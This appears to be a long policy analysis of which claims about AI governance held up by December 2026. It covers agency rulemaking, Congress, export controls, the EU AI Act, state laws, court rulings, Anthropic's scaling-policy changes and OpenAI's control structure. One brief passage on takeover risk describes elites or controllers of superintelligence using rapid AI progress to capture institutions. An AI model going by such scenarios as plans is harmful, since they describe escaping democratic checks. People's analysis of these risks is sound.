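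Judges can reject an agency's reasons for using the good cause exception, and an agency that uses it for an ordinary rule risks a lawsuit. GAO did not assess whether the reasons in its sample were good ones. Still, a planner who relies on claim 1 is depending on both the length of the procedure and officials not stretching the exception.

### What AI has sped up so far

Announced gains are much easier to find than measured ones. By January 2026, the Department of Transportation had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not published it. In a demonstration for the department's staff, a presenter asked Gemini for a sample proposal. The result looked right, but one attendee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Two federal technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it marketing.

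Other agencies have mostly given AI narrower jobs. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes tools that sort public comments and a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* quotes a report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is using generative AI to analyse comments. These tools work on a step that probably takes a small share of the total time.

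The most specific claim comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports the view of the agency's chief data officer. The NRC has become faster. It finished its safety evaluation of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. But it has made other changes at the same time, such as reusing environmental information from one application in the review of the next, so the faster review does not show how much of the time saved came from AI.

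In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced what is probably the most ambitious plan for AI in lawmaking. A new office would connect the country's laws with court rulings and data on public services, and AI would suggest amendments and help draft new laws. The government expected this to cut the time needed to make a law by up to 70%. Even if AI worked instantly, a 70% cut would be possible only if AI could do the work that takes up at least 70% of that time. This is more believable in the Emirates than in Washington, because the Emirates' federal legislature is largely advisory and fewer people can hold up a law.

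In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in which the parties agree to a decision based on documents alone. The AI analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and issues. Much of the time saved comes from the procedure itself, which has no jury, live witnesses or crowded court calendar. Public courts are moving more cautiously. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, the US judiciary's attempt to write rules for AI has run into so many objections that officials are close to shelving it.

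Even private companies seem to lose much of the gain from faster work before it produces faster results, though they have fewer required steps than government agencies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If we treat those increases as speedups and put them into the formula, AI would have accelerated work that originally took only a little over a third of the total time. The comparison is rough, and the figures don't show where the rest of the gain went. Code review, testing and release decisions are likely bottlenecks, and agencies have equivalents of all three.

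*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes figures that support the same conclusion. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff there estimated that they had become about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, and a wider survey of technical workers found a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

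Broughel (2026), an economist who studies regulation, doubts that speed is the right thing to look for. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, he argues that AI gives agencies more capacity but doesn't change their incentives, so they may produce better-looking justifications for the decisions they would have made anyway. If he is right, agencies could use much of the added capacity to write longer documents. This is somewhat plausible because final rules often run to hundreds of pages already, and each extra page of reasoning gives some protection in court.

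### Slow institutions and fast technology

Researchers who disagree sharply about AI mostly agree that institutions change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until decades later, when they had rearranged the whole factory around electric power and retrained their workers. In their view, an invention can spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, and they adapt most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

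In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress within a decade. But they expect institutions to fall behind, because many keep rigid schedules and people cannot think ten times faster. They ask the reader to imagine the last century's inventions arriving at their actual pace while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In another version, where history runs ten times faster, President Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis.

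So the two sides would probably give similar answers about claim 1. They disagree about how much would happen before the rule took effect. In the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, little changes in 26 months. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerated decade, 26 months would bring about 22 years of technological progress at the old rate, and a safety rule could be obsolete long before it took effect. It would still be true that a major regulation takes years, but the delay would be much more dangerous.

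Claims that institutions are slow become less reliable when someone succeeds in making them faster. The fear that institutions will be too slow for AI is no reason to distrust these claims. A plan that needs a regulator to act within six months is in trouble because the claims hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to the use of AI and to improve slow institutions before the acceleration starts. Each success would make claim 1 a little less reliable.

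Slow institutions can also hold back the technology. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also estimate that AI is not yet speeding up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. By their rough calculation, each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities has recently made AI research about 9% more productive, and self-sustaining acceleration would require about 15%. They think the 9% figure is rising, but they are very unsure of both numbers.

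Rapid progress could also change who holds power. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among its dangers. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that if AI advanced very quickly, regulators, laws and democratic procedures might lag behind, and political elites might gain a temporary surge of actual power, which they could use to capture those institutions. They mention this in two sentences and do not say how likely it is. Such a surge would quickly separate formal power from actual power. The steps in the table could all remain in force, with the same waiting periods and signatures, while the people whose consent once slowed things down lost their ability to refuse, or AI systems replaced them. Ordinary rules might still take years, because the people with the new power would not need to issue any.

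## What has changed and what has held in AI law and regulation

Sample claim 2, that Congress rarely passes AI statutes, was still true in December 2026. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* at the start of that month that states were still writing their own AI rules, with no comprehensive federal law in place. Several other claims that strategists relied on between 2022 and 2024 have held up less well, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI.

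### Congress

The evidence for the claim was good at the end of 2024. *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, counted 131 state AI laws in the latest year, up from one in 2016, while few federal bills passed. In May 2024, Bullock noted in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* that members of the current Congress had proposed more than 80 pieces of AI legislation.

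Congress has since passed some laws related to AI. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. On 3 December 2026 the president signed a law to speed up permits for energy projects. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the law also requires new data centres either to plan how they will pay for the extra electricity demand or to build their own power supply. Neither law places safety duties on companies that train AI models.

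Whether claim 2 is true therefore depends on what counts as an AI statute. Lawmakers often attach technology provisions to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, so someone who counts individual provisions could say that Congress legislates on AI every year. For a planner who needs Congress to regulate frontier models, the only relevant laws are those that place binding safety duties on developers of these models, and Congress has still passed none.

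Congress has been just as reluctant to pass the law that much of the industry wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Claim 2, that it is hard to assemble a majority for anything, correctly predicted this outcome too.

The November 2026 elections further challenged the claim. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most Senate bills still need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. President Trump has promised to use his veto (Landers, 2026, *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber,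 which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The FRONTIER Act is the bill to watch. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would require independent audits and reports of AI incidents. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The June draft, by one Democrat and one Republican, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the election, the Democrat, Lori Trahan, began rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws, but her Republican partner had not agreed to the changes. The larger majority has made a stronger bill possible but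 a bipartisan one less likely for now.

Congress has also kept some old habits. Lau and colleagues relay a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

AI played some part in the election result, though probably not the main one. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the polling in the Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026) points mainly to high living costs. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, though 21 of them were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, AI will have helped cause it by worrying voters, an effect that does not depend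 on automating any part of the legislative process.

### What one president can undo

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) described how regulators in the United States and the European Union were using the amount of computation used in training to identify models that might be dangerous. The US threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued.

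The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, so whether the order survived depended almost entirely on the November election. A strategist writing that summer could have given the reporting duty roughly even odds of lasting another year without predicting how AI would progress.

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations has outlasted the order. California adopted it in its 2025 frontier law, and the FRONTIER Act uses it too. The claim that "the federal government collects reports on large training runs" stopped being true, but the looser claim that American lawmakers define frontier models by computation has held so far.

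Export controls on AI chips have changed direction even more often. In October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that month that the United States had begun deliberately choking off China's access to the future of AI. For two years he looked right, as officials closed loopholes and added restrictions. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The new administration withdrew it in May, days before companies had to comply. It also blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, then reversed that decision about three months later.

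Lobbying seems to have caused the largest reversal. In December 2025, after months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Around the same time, Nvidia led a successful effort to remove the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips.

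A year later Congress was instead moving toward tighter controls on chip sales. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared three chip-control bills for the defence package. The bills were not yet law in early December 2026, and accounts of the main one differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling the newer Blackwell-class chips, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban.

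The rules now allow sales that they used to forbid, but that does not by itself show that Allen's claim failed. Of the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026, none had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling the H200 to China. Someone who read only the regulations would greatly overestimate how much China's access had improved.

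These swings happen partly because Congress exempted export controls from the usual duty to propose a rule and wait for comments, so the Commerce Department can act in days where other agencies need years. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Claim 1, that major regulations take years, does not hold for export controls, even when AI plays no part in drafting them.

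These short lifetimes fit Lewis's finding that executive action protects an agency less well than a statute does. Biden's order and the chip rules were fragile because one official could change them, not because they were about AI, so an executive order on fisheries would have been about as easy to reverse.

### Europe and Britain

In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung examined whether the EU's planned AI Act would have a "Brussels effect", in which European rules spread to the rest of the world. Companies could apply the rules everywhere because separate products cost too much, or other governments could copy the rules. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the law, and that the first was especially likely for large American companies whose systems the Act calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.

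The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act as passed in 2024, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies had lobbied for a delay, governments were worried about Europe's competitiveness, and the bodies writing the technical standards were late. The central prediction has therefore hardly been tested, because companies cannot export a compliance programme for duties that have not begun.

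The evidence on whether other governments copy the European approach is mixed. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024 that resembles it, with extra duties for "high-impact" systems. Colorado's AI Act, passed the same year, was the closest American equivalent, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the people affected. A privacy group complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

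The Act's rules for general-purpose models are a better example of AI progress changing an institution. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Parliament and national governments added one during negotiations after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The chapter's duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has thus become stricter for the newest technology and looser for older uses, so it is only partly true that the EU is regulating AI more strictly.

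By September 2026 the British government had still not introduced the frontier AI bill that strategists expected. The Labour Party had explicitly promised such legislation in its manifesto and then won a very large majority. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans, said that ministers would seek to establish legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay partly to ministers' wish to stay close to the new American administration. If those reports are right, the American election changed Britain's legislative programme.

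The British case is a reason for caution about claims 1 and 2, which are often explained by the number of people who can block a decision in Washington. A British government with a large majority can pass laws more easily than most democratic governments, but it still didn't legislate, because being able to pass a law didn't give it a reason to spend time on one.

### State laws

American states supplied much of the AI regulation that Congress did not. Soon after the Supreme Court limited the power of federal agencies in June 2024, the employment lawyers Kelley and Malaver-Reyes (2024) suggested that state and local AI laws might multiply. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 99 such laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025. Other trackers' totals differ because they define AI laws differently, but the number clearly rose.

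In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of very large models responsible for preventing catastrophes. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois has passed narrower laws. A 2024 law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment came into force in January 2026, and a 2025 law restricts AI in therapy.

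"California rejected frontier AI regulation" was true after the 2024 veto, but a second bill became law in 2025. Advances in AI probably helped it pass, but so did its weaker requirements. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, has now won a seat in Congress.

Federal officials have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the president ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law can override laws like Colorado's. Neither action is a statute, and opponents argue that presidents and agencies cannot cancel state laws.

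The pressure has still had some effect. Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled on the lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, and judged that the federal campaign may have reduced the number of states legislating without much reducing the number of laws.

### Two court rulings that had nothing to do with AI

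Since 1984, federal courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over fishing regulations. SCOTUSblog gives the vote as 6 to 2, with one justice taking no part.

A month before the ruling, Bullock wrote that most commentators expected the doctrine to fall or weaken. He predicted that agencies would then lose more lawsuits and become reluctant to try controversial readings of old statutes, leading to fewer and less aggressive regulations. He thought partisan gridlock made Congress unlikely to restore the doctrine soon. After the decision, Amon (2024), in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*, also saw a danger to AI rules in particular. By contrast, Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron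 Means for AI* argued that the effects would take years to appear and might be smaller than people were forecasting, and that state bills would hardly be affected.

Bullock was right about the Court and Congress, but his prediction about regulation is harder to score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a shift towards deregulation in federal policy, though the main reason seems to be that voters elected a president who wanted fewer AI rules. *Loper Bright* probably played no part, because courts can't strike down rules that agencies never write. A strategist who checked only the outcome would therefore probably attribute the shift to the wrong cause.

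The other ruling concerned the FTC's independence. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without citing any of these reasons. The Supreme Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by 6 votes to 3, and overruled whatever was left of the 1935 decision.

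Some AI proposals now before Congress would create an independent safety agency. Congress can still create one, but the president can dismiss its leaders at will if the agency enforces the law as the FTC does. In its FTC ruling, the Supreme Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. On the same day, it ruled narrowly against the firing of a Fed governor because the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

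*Chevron* lasted 40 years and *Humphrey's Executor* 91, much longer than any of the AI rules that failed, but both showed signs of weakening years before they ended. The Supreme Court had not used *Chevron* to decide a case since 2016, and it had refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor* in 2010 and again in 2020. The FTC commissioners lost their jobs fifteen months before the ruling that ended *Humphrey's Executor*, so a planner who waited for that ruling would have spent more than a year relying on an independence the FTC no longer had.

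The FTC also shows that a power a strategist hopes to use can be turned to a different purpose, which Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. Bullock cited the FTC as an agency that could regulate AI under existing laws. By July 2026 the commission was down to two voting members, and both voted to seek comment on the statement against state AI laws.

### Results by kind of claim

| Kind of claim | Claim | Position by December 2026 | Main cause |
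|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rule | Courts defer to agencies on ambiguous statutes | False since June 2024 | Court |
| Formal rule | The president needs a reason to fire an FTC commissioner | False in practice since March 2025, in law since June 2026 | Election, then court |
| Formal rule | Developers report large training runs to the US government (Heim and Koessler) | False since January 2025 | Election |
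| Formal rule | The US keeps advanced AI chips from China (Allen) | Weakened on paper, less so in practice | Lobbying |
| Formal rule | Most EU high-risk duties start in August 2026 | False | Lobbying, late standards |
| Practice | Congress rarely passes AI statutes | True | No change |
| Practice | Congress will not soon restore *Chevron* (Bullock) | True | No change |
| Practice | Britain will pass a frontier AI law | Not so far | Politics, including the US election |
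| Practice | State AI laws will multiply (Kelley and Malaver-Reyes) | True | Inaction in Congress, public concern about AI |
| Incentive | Without *Chevron*, agencies will write fewer AI rules (Bullock) | Right result, probably for another reason | Election |
| Incentive | Companies will apply EU rules worldwide (Siegmann and Anderljung) | Mostly untested | EU delay |
| Regularity | Other governments will copy the EU (Siegmann and Anderljung) | Mixed | Lobbying and lawsuits in Colorado |

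Claims about formal rules held up worst, although Williamson expected such rules to last for decades. Two of the five rules were old doctrines included in the table because they were overturned, and two others rested on executive action. The claims about Congress held because they were predictions that it would not act. AI progress was not the main cause of any of these failures, but it contributed more clearly to new rules, such as the EU's chapter on general-purpose models.

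These claims don't give a reliable failure rate, because the result depends on who picks them, and changes are much easier to remember than things that stayed the same. Four of the twelve claims failed outright, which would imply a half-life of about five years if all twelve had been at risk for three years. Adding twelve dull claims that stayed true, such as the claim that a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, would raise the half-life to about eleven years.

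A fair sample would start from documents instead of outcomes. Researchers could take every AI governance report that a fixed list of institutes published from 2022 to 2024, extract all the checkable statements about institutions, and draw 300 at random. They would write down what would make each one false before looking up what happened, and have two people score each claim separately. Claims that are still true would stay in the calculation, counted as having lasted at least until the date of scoring. With a ten-year half-life, about 39 of the 300 would fail within two years, enough to estimate the yearly failure rate at roughly 5% to 9% if claims failed independently. But a single election can falsify dozens of claims, so the real range would be wider. A matching sample from a field such as pesticides or pensions would show whether claims about AI policy go out of date faster than claims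 in that field.

Forecasting tournaments are a partial substitute, because their questions have set dates and rules for deciding the answers. They have tested forecasts of AI capabilities more thoroughly than forecasts of AI policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Scores for a comparable set of questions on AI law are hard to find, so it is unclear whether forecasters predict legislation any better than AI progress.

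## How AI developers have changed their ownership, policies and positions

Sample claim 3, that a leading developer will keep its published pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, stayed true for less than fourteen months after the end of 2024. Anthropic, the company best known for such a pledge, removed its pledge on 24 February 2026.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) set out safety levels for increasingly dangerous models and listed the safeguards each level required. The company would test a model repeatedly during training. If the model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training until they were. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government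 proposal, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

From the start, the pledge's 2023 text allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. A footnote now let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. So the pledge that strategists relied on at the end of 2024 already depended on what rivals did. Many readers still thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

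Anthropic made smaller changes in 2025. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In March 2025 it recorded in the policy's changelog that it would not keep this promise, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for the third level, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Later that month it applied the third level's safeguards to a model for the first time. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, which may well have been sound, but each change removed a requirement shortly before the company would have had to meet it.

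Version 3.0, in February 2026, split the policy in two. One part lists what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing safeguards. The other lists what the whole industry ought to do, and here Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company will still delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
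- All the competitors with such models can make a strong safety case themselves. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, roughly that a model could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. The new pledge therefore applies mainly when a pause would set Anthropic back little against its rivals. This removes most of the tension between claim 3 and claim 5 (that rivalry stops any one developer from slowing down alone).

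Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The second was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

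Holden Karnofsky, who had developed nearcasting, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, added a reason based on incentives inside the company. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause that could badly damage Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think the company had judged unreasonably. He also doubted that a pause by one company would alarm anyone while the evidence was ambiguous, and thought it would more likely look like a false alarm. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, similarly told *TIME* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

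Critics replied that the pledge had been useful even if Anthropic never acted on it. Williams and Freund argue that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. They also argue that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a published report of high risk would attract less attention. They worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges without adding the risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Still, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

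Well-informed readers had discounted Anthropic's pledge to pause before the company withdrew it, because they considered what Anthropic would lose by pausing as well as what the pledge said. Karnofsky did not believe that such a policy would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. The other leading developers had given themselves similar flexibility. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind's pledge had always included an alternative to pausing.

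Claim 3 failed because Anthropic rewrote the pledge, and nobody has shown that it broke the old one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause even when the policy did not require it, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported. It would have been hard to predict the company's actions from either the old pledge or its removal.

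### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit without shareholders. In March 2019 its board created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control, because OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The board needed only the agreement of the investors who chose to join. OpenAI now had investors to satisfy, but it was still accurate to say that a non-profit board controlled it.

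On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the authority to dismiss him, and no shareholder could outvote them. But Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

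OpenAI's directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not keep the company running without him. Microsoft and the employees together reversed the board's decision, although Microsoft had no board seat and the employees had no vote. A strategist who asked beforehand who could leave and who owned the computers could have suspected that the board's actual power was limited.

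In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The non-profit would have owned shares but given up control. This change needed many more people to agree, including Microsoft, which had to exchange its rights for new ones, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could go to court to protect the charity's assets. After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

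OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, but the company no longer capped investors' profits.

| Claim about OpenAI | After March 2019 | After November 2023 | After October 2025 |
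|---|---|---|---|
| A non-profit controls it | True | True on paper | True on paper |
| The board can dismiss the chief executive | True, as far as anyone knew | True on paper, false when the board tried | True on paper, untested |
| Investors' profits have a limit | True | True | False |
| Directors put the mission before profit | True on paper | True on paper | Required on safety and security, otherwise a balance |

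On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust controls Anthropic only while the founders or the staff side with it. In OpenAI's case, the staff sided with their chief executive.

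KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders' control will also end once most of them have left. Their special share will then disappear, and the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. A strategist can't know when this will happen, but can watch for founders leaving.

### Positions that companies reversed

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable models. By August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Two months later Altman agreed at another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.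 The statement "OpenAI supports binding regulation" was therefore true, then doubtful, then true again within three and a half years, though the company's preference for national rules over state ones changed much less.

Meta has stopped releasing its leading model openly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published an essay in favour of releasing models for anyone to download and modify. He argued that Meta could do this because, unlike its rivals, it did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and in April 2026 the company kept its new leading model, Muse Spark, closed. Meta still releases some open models, but it is no longer true that its best model is open.

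Google's pledge on weapons lasted longer. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both promises on 4 February 2025. In the accompanying post, two executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

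### What makes a policy worth keeping

Adopting a responsible policy can help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies often then take an interest in the same practice. Amodei is describing the company he runs, but his account is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. The recruiting advantage probably shrinks once rivals copy the practice.

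A promise can become far more expensive to keep even if its text stays the same. Anthropic was a small company when it promised in 2023 to keep its finances ready for a pause. By October 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, it had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing. A company with such commitments needs its revenue to grow, and a long pause would threaten that growth, even though the 2023 policy would have kept some revenue coming in by letting customers continue to use existing models.

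Investors can make funding depend on a company restructuring. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, agreed in March 2025, could have shrunk to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. Competition makes policies that slow a company down harder to keep, as both Anthropic and Google argued. Governments can restrain these changes or encourage them. The attorneys general helped to keep OpenAI's non-profit in control, while Anthropic cited Washington's emphasis on competitiveness as a reason to loosen its pledge.

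A company will tend to drop a policy when the policy's drawbacks outweigh its benefits by enough to justify the effort and expense of changing it. That effort and expense depend largely on how many people must agree to the change.

| Kind of commitment | Who must agree to change it | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog pledge | Executives | Google on weapons | Google deleted it after six years and eight months |
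| Board policy | The board | Anthropic on pausing | Anthropic removed it after two years and five months |
| Contract | Every party | OpenAI's board alone decides when it has built human-level AI, which would limit Microsoft's rights | In October 2025 the parties agreed that an expert panel must confirm it |
| Charter | The board and usually shareholders, with state officials able to intervene if a charity is involved | The non-profit's control of OpenAI | It survived an attempt to end it |
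| Statute | A legislature and usually an executive, or a court | SB 53, California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 |

Google's blog pledge lasted longer than Anthropic's board policy, although fewer people had to agree to delete Google's pledge. A commitment that one person can cancel may last for years if nobody has much reason to cancel it. For most of the time the pledge was in place, Google probably gave up little by keeping it.

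Anthropic's board also had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but it did not need the trust's approval. Later, in April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust some formal power, the right to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports.

A contract binds a company only as long as the other party wants it to. Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite their agreement without consulting the people human-level AI might harm, so a contract with a commercial partner is weak protection for the public. Charters are harder to change, but they often permit good behaviour without requiring it. For example, the law would let a public benefit corporation's board keep its chief executive even when it could defend a dismissal in court. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that the board could win such a case even if it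 expected shareholders to lose heavily, as long as it had properly considered their interests.

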